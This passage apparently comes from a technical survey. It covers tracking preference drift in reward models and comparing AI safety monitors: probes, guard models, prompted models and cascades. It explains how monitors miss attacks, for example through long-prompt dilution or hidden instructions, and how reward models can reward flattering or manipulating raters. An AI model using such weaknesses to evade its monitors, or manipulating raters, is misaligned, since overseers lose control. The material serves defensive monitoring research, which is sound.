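Keeping to Bob's original preferences can also go wrong. If he already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer trained the reward model, the system's best strategy is to keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Retraining on new comparisons doesn't necessarily help, because Bob now asks for more conspiracy theories.

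Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including a person's initial, current and final preferences, and found that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious. They regard standard training on human feedback as closest to following final preferences, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. The system can then gain by flattering raters or hiding information from them. One of the objectives they propose allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

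In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influencing preferences is unavoidable, since even asking people what they prefer helps to form their preferences. Schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately. Kanwal and Tran would therefore regulate how a system changes preferences, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and are not manipulated.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preference changes by their cause. If people have learned something, their new preferences are better informed, which is a reason to follow them. But if their preferences have drifted, or have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, the new ones are no better informed than the old. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) adds that a group's preferences might be easier to satisfy when they are less diverse, which could give a system an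 incentive to manipulate people.

The dispute matters in practice only if developers can tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and people's choices alone don't show the difference. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case also fits stories in which the influence seems desirable. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the participants who simplified their decisions were tired or had worked out what they cared about. A model should follow the change only in the second case.

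Asking people about the change is more direct. In *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, participants judged whether each preference the system had extracted was genuine, temporary, specific to one context, or incorrect. A reward model's developer could ask a similar question of a sample of raters who reverse their answers. It seems reasonable to follow changes that raters confirm and can explain, but to be more cautious about changes found only among heavy users of the assistant.

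### A reward that depends on time

Once a developer decides to follow current preferences, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model no longer suits the archive. If raters used to prefer one answer and now prefer the other, the model treats the disagreement as noise. The dynamic Bradley-Terry model instead lets each answer's score depend on the time t:

P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t)).

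If the gap between the scores moves from 0.4 to −0.4, the share of raters who prefer a falls from 60% to 40%.

Estimating a separate set of scores for every past date would take a great deal of data. Son and colleagues estimate only the scores at the present time, T, and give each comparison a weight that depends on its age. For a reward model, the loss is

L = −Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ)),

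where tᵢ is the time of comparison i and the discount factor γ works as before. At γ = 0.95, comparisons about 14 periods older than the newest count half as much, and as γ approaches 1 the loss becomes the ordinary one.

Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), uses these weights to train a policy without a separate reward model. Like ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains the policy to give chosen answers a higher implicit reward than rejected ones, but it multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight.

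Son and colleagues prove a bound for policies whose scores are linear in d features. Let B be the total distance that the best d coefficients travel over T periods. With γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)) and n comparisons, the regret is at most of order

d √B n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithms. Regret here means how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best policy, judged by today's preferences. If B stays fixed, sixteen times as many comparisons halve the bound. When preferences are stable, standard methods need only four times as many. If preferences keep moving at the same speed, B grows with the archive and the bound stops shrinking.

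The formula for γ also implies that a more flexible model has to keep more of its old data. At the same drift rate, quadrupling the number of features halves 1 − γ. If γ was 0.95, it becomes 0.975, and the effective sample grows from 39 periods to 79. To use the formula, the developer must know an upper limit on B, which is rarely possible.

### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with eight features and 100 periods, in which the preferences rotated during the middle third. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window of the right length eventually reached about the same accuracy, but it took more training steps and was more sensitive to the choice of length.

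They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on three datasets with artificial dates:

- **Global opinions.** Survey preferences moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was right on more than 60% of test pairs, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference.
- **UltraFeedback.** One reward model labelled the pairs before a change point and another labelled them afterwards. The later the change and the more labels it reversed, the further ordinary DPO fell behind.
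- **Helpful and harmless.** The labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO led by more than 10 percentage points.

Across the tests with sudden changes, the lead reached as much as 20 points. When preferences were stable, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO.

Late changes hurt ordinary DPO so much because it weights all comparisons equally. If the change comes at period 81 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. Discounting older comparisons with γ = 0.95 gives the new ones about 65% of the total weight.

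In the helpfulness and safety tests, the researchers chose the date of the change and calculated γ from it. For a change at period 80, their formula gives γ = 0.77. A developer facing an unannounced change would have to guess the date.

Two papers from 2026 also simulate the drift. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) starts with real ratings from 1,500 people but imposes the change by reversing some users' preferences. *CAPTURE* uses a language model to write the episodes in which preferences change, following set patterns such as a sudden replacement or a transition over three to five events.

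These experiments show that discounting works when many preferences reverse, but they don't establish that real preferences change enough to justify discarding data. The ranking on Chatbot Arena held steady in 2024, so discounting those comparisons would have thrown away data for little benefit, unless opposite changes on different topics cancelled out in the ranking.

### What discounting leaves for a flexible head

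A team that collects 1,000 comparisons a week for three years has an archive of 156,000. With γ = 0.95 a week, its effective sample is only 39,000.

Suppose the backbone is fixed and the head can represent the true scores. Fitting d weights without a penalty then adds roughly d/(2n) to the loss on new comparisons, where n is the effective sample size. If raters choose the better answer 75% of the time on every pair, a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.562. One that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693, so the most that training can gain is 0.131. The table shows how much of this gain the team loses to estimation error, leaving out any error from outdated labels:

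| Head | Whole archive | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 weights | 10% | 40% | more than all of it |
| 86 effective weights | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% |

The second row uses the head from the earlier example, in which a penalty made 4,096 weights behave like about 86. The formula is rough, and it is too optimistic when there are few comparisons per weight.

With the unpenalised head, moving from the whole archive to γ = 0.95 loses an extra 30% of the possible gain, so discounting is worthwhile only if outdated labels were reducing the gain by more than that. With the penalised head, the extra loss is about 0.6%, so discounting is reasonable even if the team only suspects drift. A penalty adds some bias, which the table also omits.

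A head with a hidden layer of 128 units has about 525,000 weights, or 13 for every effective comparison, so it would need a strong penalty or early stopping.

### Correcting a stable reward

Discounting ages every part of the reward at the same rate. But people who come to prefer longer answers still want the facts to be right. An alternative is to keep a stable reward r₀ and add a small correction that changes over time:

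r(a, t) = r₀(a) + δ₁(t) f₁(a) + … + δₖ(t) fₖ(a).

Each f is a feature of the answer that the developer expects people to change their minds about, such as its length or use of lists, and each δ is the current adjustment to that feature's weight.

In the example, the team could fit r₀ with 4,096 weights on the whole archive and five corrections on the last four weeks of data. The corrections add 5/8,000, or about 0.0006, to the loss. The total estimation error is then about 11% of the possible gain instead of 40%, and the reward can adapt within a month. But if people change their minds about something outside the five features, the corrections don't capture the change and the old labels continue to bias the model.

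Chen and colleagues' results provide some support from real, dated votes. For each model, they estimated how much harsher voters had become each month, using only pairs that didn't include that model. Allowing for this reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. One number a month was enough because these votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models they examined. However, the correction applied to judgements of whether answers were acceptable, and nobody used it to train a reward model.

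Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's method doesn't require the developer to choose the features in advance. It helps a small model learn which answers each user likes, and it tracks how uncertain the model is about each direction in its features. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 for both length and formality. The user then rates an answer that differs only in length, and the rating is 0.8 away from the prediction. If this error is larger than the recent average error for that user, the method adds a multiple of 0.8² to the squared uncertainty about length. With a multiplier of 0.5, the uncertainty about length rises to about 0.57, while that about formality stays at 0.1. The model then tries answers of different lengths without having to relearn what the user thinks about formality.

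In the tests with reversed ratings, this selective forgetting beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. Under moderate drift, it also scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating, and the two did about equally well when preferences were stable. A model that was never updated scored 0.480, below the 0.537 for choosing at random. The method needs a steady supply of ratings from each user, which most reward-model datasets don't have.

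### Weighting raters by current reliability

Sometimes preferences stay the same while the raters become less careful. Discounting then discards old labels that may be better than the new ones. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates each rater's current accuracy from how often raters agree, without knowing any correct answers.

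Suppose raters make independent errors and rater i is right with probability pᵢ. The rate at which raters i and j agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is

Cᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

With three raters, (2p₁ − 1)² = C₁₂C₁₃/C₂₃. If the three values are C₁₂ = 0.48, C₁₃ = 0.16 and C₂₃ = 0.12, then 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first rater is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 60% for the other two. (The method assumes that every rater does better than chance, since three raters who were usually wrong would agree just as often.)

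The best way to combine the three raters' votes is to weight each rater by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% give weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so the first rater can outvote the other two together. If the first rater gets tired and falls to 60%, their agreement rate with the second rater drops from 74% to 56%. Their weight falls to 0.41, and the second rater can now outvote the other two.

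The algorithm chooses its window much as Mazzetto and Upfal's does, but it compares agreement rates instead of error rates. In experiments on synthetic data, images and video, it stayed accurate as the labellers' reliability changed, while fixed-window methods did not. The estimates become much less certain when the labellers' accuracy is close to chance. If the least accurate labeller's margin above 50% falls from 30 points to 10, the guaranteed error bound becomes nine times as large.

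Using this method for preferences raises two problems. It needs several raters to judge the same pairs, but many preference datasets have only one vote per pair. It also assumes that each pair has a correct answer. If two of five raters come to prefer longer answers before the others do, they start to disagree with the majority, so the algorithm would treat them as less accurate and give their votes less weight. A developer can reduce this risk by estimating reliability only on pairs with a checkable answer, such as maths problems, and applying the resulting weights to questions of taste.

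## Monitor size, from linear probes to language models

Developers can choose from a wider range of sizes for a monitor than for a reward model. The part trained on labels can have from a few thousand weights to several billion. Developers can also skip training and ask an existing language model whether a prompt is harmful.

### The range of sizes

The smallest common monitor is a linear probe, which computes its score the same way as a reward model's linear head. A multilayer probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, and an attention probe also learns which parts of the text to weight most heavily. A guard model is far larger, because its trained part is a whole language model. Developers instruct a prompted language model in words, so they use labelled examples only to choose between wordings.

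McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared how well most of these kinds of monitors detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm, as with medical advice. The monitored model was Llama-3.3-70B, and their probes read one of its layers, which has 8,192 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word).

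| Monitor | Weights trained on labels | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Attention probe | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Fine-tuned model, 8 billion parameters | about 8 billion | 16 billion |
| Prompted model, 70 billion parameters | none | 140 billion |

The probes add little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. A guard model with 8 billion parameters has to process the text itself, which takes about a million times as much computation as the attention probe.

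Two probes with exactly the same weights can behave very differently on new inputs, depending on how they combine the tokens. The number of trained weights therefore doesn't determine how well a monitor copes with drift, and having few weights doesn't necessarily make a linear probe the safest choice when labels are scarce.

### How a probe combines many tokens

A language model computes separate activations for every token, so a probe has to pool them into one score for the whole text. Let aⱼ be the activations at token j, n the number of tokens and w the probe's weights. Mean pooling averages the token scores:

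f = (1/n) Σ w·aⱼ.

Attention pooling uses a second set of weights, q, to decide how much each token counts:

f = Σ e^(q·aⱼ) (w·aⱼ) / Σ e^(q·aⱼ).

The maximum of rolling means averages the scores over every run of T consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

f = max over i of (1/T) Σ w·aⱼ, where j runs from i to i + T − 1.

Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens. Each of these tokens scores 5, and every other token scores −1. The monitor flags the prompt if f is above 0. In the attention probe, q·a is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one. The rolling window covers ten tokens.

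| Prompt length | Mean | Attention | Rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.20 | 4.84 | 5 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.94 | 2.60 | 5 |
| 900,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.90 | 5 |

Mean pooling already misses the request in a 10,000-token prompt. Attention pooling works on longer prompts, but its weights always add up to 1, so in a very long prompt the many harmless tokens take most of the weight. The rolling mean averages over one short stretch at a time, so the length of the rest of the prompt doesn't affect it.

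### Probes trained on short prompts and tested on long ones

Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern on Gemini. They trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, in which the attacks were shorter than 10,000 tokens, and tested them on much longer prompts. They made the long benign prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests, and built the long attacks in a similar way.

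Their attention and rolling-means probes are more flexible than the formulas above. Both first pass each token's activations through a small network with two layers of 100 units, and then pool the result with ten separate sets of weights, called heads. The rolling version also takes an attention-weighted average within each window. The table includes several variants that keep only maximum scores:

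| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling means, 10 heads | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Rolling means, 20 heads | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Maximum, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |

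The two linear probes have the same number of weights and the same training. In the second, the developer changes only the pooling after training. The score becomes a moving average along the text, in which each new token counts for half, and the probe reports the highest value of that average. This change cut the share of missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7% but raised the false alarm rate to 13.6%. The same happened when the researchers swapped the pooling rule of an attention-trained probe.

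Taking the maximum score causes more false alarms on longer texts because more tokens have a chance to score above the threshold. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. A rolling mean is less prone to this because several neighbouring tokens have to score high together. Doubling the number of heads made little difference to the rolling-means probe, but it raised the plain-maximum probe's already high false alarm rate enough to make that probe useless.

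These figures also depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose on validation data with no long prompts. A higher threshold might have improved the results of some maximum-based probes. The table shows the results a developer would get without having seen long prompts beforehand, as is usual when inputs drift.

The plain attention probe had enough capacity to handle long prompts. When the researchers also trained one on long prompts, it missed 1.3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long benign prompts. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations of million-token prompts did not fit in the training hardware's memory. Changing the pooling rule gave a similar result without any long training examples.

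The number of weights was a poor guide to overfitting here too. If Gemini's layer has 4,096 activations (the paper doesn't give the number), the small network and its ten heads have about 420,000 weights, or more than 130 per training example. The researchers still saw little or no overfitting on their validation sets after 1,000 passes over the data. They also trained each design from 100 random starts. Picking the start that did best on validation data typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design was 3.9 points better than the mean linear probe.

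The linear probe may be better than this comparison suggests. On public classification tasks without drift, a linear probe trained with the same setup had a median AUROC of 0.81, whereas an earlier study reached about 0.95 by training the same kind of classifier with ordinary logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Poor training may therefore explain some of the linear probe's errors on short prompts, though dilution is enough to explain the long attacks it missed. Plain attention pooling did slightly better than rolling means on the tasks without drift, so the advantage of rolling means seems specific to the change in length.

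### Few labels, and text where everything counts

McKenzie and colleagues got the opposite result for pooling. They trained probes on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests to use software tools. None of the texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Attention pooling and mean pooling were among the best rules, and taking the maximum of 40-token rolling means did worse.

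The two tasks differ in where the evidence appears. A request for an attack can be confined to a single passage of a long prompt, but the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it. The attention probe classified a harmless message as high-stakes when someone collecting a food delivery mentioned an emergency exit, and it changed its answer when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A probe that keeps only the highest-scoring stretch of text is presumably even more easily misled by such words.

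Size did matter when labels were scarce. The mean probe was the most accurate when trained on few examples, while the attention probe, which has twice as many weights, needed more examples to overtake it. This is the usual tradeoff between bias and variance. The probes also learned more from small training sets than a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and about as much as one with 1 billion. But with all the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model tended to do better than the probes.

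A few labels from deployment can make up for a lot of drift. McKenzie and colleagues took probes trained on the synthetic conversations and trained them further on examples from the target datasets. As few as 32 examples improved the results, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The synthetic data still helped even with 256 target examples. The fine-tuned language models didn't get the same extra training, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of monitor gains more from it.

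Collecting those 32 examples may be harder than it sounds, because half of them were high-stakes. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, a developer who labels conversations at random has to read about 16,000 to find 16. Searching the conversations the current probe scores highest would be quicker, but would miss the kinds of high-stakes conversation that the probe fails to detect.

### A linear probe and a larger one on unseen datasets

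*When Benchmarks Lie* compares heads of different sizes with a leave-one-dataset-out test. Each round keeps one dataset out of training and uses it only for evaluation. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool output, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary requests. Two of the datasets are so similar that the test treats them as one, so there are 17 rounds.

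A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test examples come from the same datasets. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. The chance that a random harmful prompt scores below a random benign one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

The likely cause is a spurious feature of the kind Sagawa and colleagues studied in images. Most of the datasets contain only harmful prompts or only benign ones, so a probe can classify a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. For example, an email's layout is enough to identify a collection of ordinary office emails. A separate linear classifier correctly identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

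Restricting the probe didn't solve this. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of malicious emails but fell by 34.4 points on attacks hidden in tool output, so some of these directions seem to carry information about harm. The study tested seven remedies, including several ways of reweighting the data, and none raised overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

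The larger head was a network with a hidden layer of 512 units. It has about 2.1 million weights, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe, and it did worse on held-out data by one measure but hardly at all by another:

| Head | AUROC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.912 | 81.8% |
| Two-layer network | 0.841 | 80.1% |

Accuracy counts only which side of the threshold a prompt falls on, but AUROC also depends on how low the missed attacks score. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful prompts and scores them above every benign prompt. If the missed 20% still score above 60% of the benign prompts, the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. If they score above only 20% of them, it is 0.84. So the network may make about as many mistakes as the linear probe but make them with more confidence. That would be a real disadvantage in a monitor, because lowering the threshold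 would recover fewer of the missed attacks. (The AUROC also compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so a difference in scale between rounds could lower it too.)

The linear probe's higher overall accuracy is not a good reason to choose it, because the lead comes entirely from one dataset. The network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 held-out datasets and less accurate on four. But on a set of 9,998 malicious emails, the linear probe caught 71.4% and the network only 45.8%. Without that dataset, the network would be ahead by about 0.7 points.

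Giving a linear head more inputs had no consistent effect either. The study also trained linear classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features, which re-express a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 entries, and held-out accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 81.8% for plain activations. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, accuracy was higher with the longer list, at 76.2% compared with 68.3%.

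### Larger backbones beneath the probe

A developer can also keep the head linear and put it on a larger backbone. For a probe this is usually not a free choice, since the backbone is the model that the developer wants to monitor. The table shows the AUROC of probes on five backbones, with linear probes in the first column and attention probes in the second:

| Backbone | Harmful prompts, dataset held out | High-stakes conversations |
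|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.829 | – |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.845 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.912 | 0.887 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.910 | 0.916 |

In the first column, from *When Benchmarks Lie*, the score rises by 0.091 from the smallest model to the 27-billion-parameter one, but most of the rise is between the Qwen and Llama families. Within the Qwen family, doubling the size added 0.016. Within the Llama family, a model almost nine times as large did no better, though that run was incomplete and used only 299 prompts from one of the larger datasets. McKenzie and colleagues, however, found an improvement of 0.029 between the same two Llama models. Larger backbones may help probes a little, but the comparison between families can't separate the effect of size from differences in training.

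A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee a better monitor at a given threshold. The probe on Gemma-3-27B had the highest AUROC in the first column, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 68.3%, compared with 81.8% for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma probe ranked prompts from new datasets well but scored too many of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

A probe can also use more layers of the same backbone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past the safeguards, all by people whose attempts they had excluded from training. A probe that used every layer missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that used fewer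 layers missed more.

The more robust linear head in this test was also the larger one, because reading every layer multiplies the number of trained weights. But the researchers had plenty of labels. They used only about a quarter of their training data because adding the rest didn't improve the probe, which suggests that variance was no longer the main source of error. With only a few hundred labels, the smaller head might well be more robust.

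### Guard models of different sizes

Guard models have far more trained weights than any probe, but they can still fail badly on new attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts, most from published collections and 145 new. Young expected the larger models to do better.

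Size was a poor predictor of how well a model's accuracy held up on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, the smallest drop among the ten models, which included a newer 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The 5B model was also one of two that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

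These results are weak evidence about the effect of capacity, however, because the models differ so much in strictness. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful and 10 were benign, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 93% and one that flagged nothing 7%. Across the whole test, the LlamaGuard models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, were right on 97% to 99% of benign prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Their low accuracy may come from a narrow definition of harm or a high threshold rather than from their size.

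The mix of harmful and benign prompts also affects the drop in accuracy between the two sets. By the paper's totals, the published prompts were 800 harmful and 500 benign. A model that detects harm equally well in both sets, catching 20% of harmful prompts and passing 98% of benign ones, would have an accuracy of 50% on the published prompts and 25% on the new ones.

This can't explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop. To reach 91.0% on the published prompts, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful ones. On the new prompts it was right 49 times, so it caught at most 36% of the harmful ones. Young suggests that the published prompts may have been in the models' training data. A fair comparison of sizes would set every model's threshold to give the same false positive rate, but ten benign prompts are too few to measure that rate.

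*When Benchmarks Lie* compares guard models with the linear probe on a larger set of prompts. The probe's results again come from datasets held out of its training. The next table shows what share of each kind of attack the monitors caught, with the probe's threshold at 0.9:

| Monitor | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Hidden instructions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
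| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Linear probe | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

LlamaGuard is much better than the probe at plain harmful requests, which its developers trained it to recognise, and much worse at hidden instructions. The probe also benefited from its training data, which usually included other datasets with the same kind of attack. There were two datasets of plain harmful requests, and a probe with a threshold of 0.5 caught 71.1% of the requests when each dataset was held out separately, but 44.6% when both were held out together. Training on the same kind of attack seems to have mattered more than the monitor's size.

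### Prompted language models

A prompted language model can't overfit the labels, because it has no weights trained on them. Comparing prompted models of different sizes therefore shows the effect of pretraining alone, which is large within a model family. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, prompted Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.766, 0.916 and 0.970. (Another part of the paper gives 0.877 and 0.929 for the two larger models, but the order is the same.) The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.916, lower than either figure for the same model when prompted.

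This advantage comes with less control over false alarms. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports tests of four prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B to look for hidden instructions. With one wording, it caught 11.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of benign texts. When the prompt told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93.0% but flagged 18.9%. A prompt with three worked examples caught 46.0% at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while the linear probe caught 68.2% at almost the same rate. The developer can adjust the probe's false positive rate in small steps by moving its threshold, but rewording a prompt can have unpredictable effects.

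More expensive models don't always make better monitors either. On the Gemini tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher weighted error than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.21% against 2.04%). Pro missed 16.0% of short attacks and Flash missed 8.6%, but Pro raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions about security. As with the guard models, much of the difference seems to be that one model is stricter, in this case Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three, missed 55.4% of the long attacks, so even a language model that reads the whole text can miss an attack in a very long prompt.

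### Combining a small monitor with a large one

A cascade lets developers use a large monitor without running it on everything. The first stage is usually a probe with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the cascade treats the prompt as benign.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, it treats the prompt as harmful.
- If the score lies between them, a language model decides.

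The average compute per prompt is c₁ + s × c₂, where c₁ is the compute used by the first stage, c₂ is that used by the second, and s is the share of prompts that reach the second stage. If the first stage is a probe, c₁ is almost zero. If 8% of prompts then go to the language model, and they are of average length, the cascade uses about 8% as much compute as running that model on every prompt.

To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues sort the validation prompts by probe score and start with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then work inwards from both ends, letting the probe classify the lowest-scoring prompts as benign and the highest-scoring ones as harmful. At each step they choose the end where skipping a call to the language model adds less error. Skipping a call can even reduce the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language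 model gets wrong.

Their cascade had its lowest error, below that of either monitor alone, when it passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It beat Flash even at around one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second monitor and averaged the two monitors' scores. When the second monitor was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, sending it 40% of the texts gave about the same AUROC as using it alone on all of them. A fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model performed worse than the probe, but combining the two worked better than using either alone. Adding a prompted model of the same size made the results worse.

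The median rule works in their test because half the texts are high-stakes, which puts the uncertain cases near the median. In real traffic, where harmful prompts are rare, the median prompt is clearly benign, and the rule would waste the second stage on similar prompts. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the rule in a deployed system.

Cunningham and colleagues use one threshold instead of two. Their probe can clear an exchange (a prompt and the answer so far) or pass it on to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it can't block it alone. For exchanges passed on, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

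Most of the reduction in compute came from replacing the cascade's first stage with the probe. An earlier version screened all traffic with a language model about a third the size of the second-stage model and passed on about 10%. It therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on all traffic, and more than three-quarters of that was for screening. With the probe, the figure is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. The reported reduction is about fortyfold compared with an older system that ran one large classifier on every exchange.

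The new system also held up best when people tried to break it. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. With so few successes, the difference in rates could easily be due to chance, but the tests gave no sign that the new system was weaker, even though it uses less compute.

### Why different monitors help each other

Like an ensemble of reward models, a cascade benefits most when its members make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded attacks, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two fine-tuned language models. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also missed fewer attacks than the two language models together, although the probe takes almost no compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used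 for the test, which biases the results upward, but equal weights did nearly as well. Adding a probe on a large model to a small guard model seems to work better than adding a second small guard model, perhaps because the probe uses the larger model's representations of the text.

Averaging can't help with prompts that never reach the second stage. If the probe clears 5% of attacks and the second stage misses 10% of the rest, the cascade misses 14.5%. Input drift can raise that 5% without anyone noticing. A linear probe with mean pooling would give a long attack almost the same score as ordinary code, so the cascade would clear it without sending it to the language model. Sending a small random sample of cleared prompts to the second stage would reveal this failure if such attacks were common enough to turn up in the sample.

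The stages can also sit inside a single probe. Kramár and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues both describe a design by Oldfield and colleagues that adds products of activations to a linear probe:

f = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

The monitor can compute the linear part first and add further terms only when a case is unclear. The degree of the polynomial determines both its capacity and how much compute it needs. With 4,096 activations there are about 8.4 million pairwise products, including squares, so an unrestricted second term has about 2,000 times as many weights as the linear one. A developer with few labeled examples would have to restrict that term heavily or leave it out.

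### When the monitored model changes

If the new model has a different number of activations per layer, the old probe doesn't fit. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 and Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192. If the number is the same, the probe still runs, but its scores can shift. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%.

In a cascade, a shift of that kind would change the cost as well as the errors. If that threshold decided which prompts go to the second-stage language model, the cost of running that model would rise about fifteenfold. A shift in the other direction would save money but let more attacks through unnoticed.

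Retraining a probe takes little compute if the developer has kept the labelled texts. The new model has to process them once, because activations stored from the old model are of no use. Training a probe then took McKenzie and colleagues at most two hours on a single graphics processor. A fine-tuned guard model can also label new texts. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a larger classifier and found these labels about as good as their original ones.

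Even a probe retrained for a new model may miss attacks that the old one caught. When the dataset of attacks hidden in tool output was held out of training, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of those attacks. Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer, and one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Probes on the two Llama models had almost the same average accuracy across all the datasets, so a developer who checked only the average after upgrading to the larger model would have missed the loss.

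## Detecting drift

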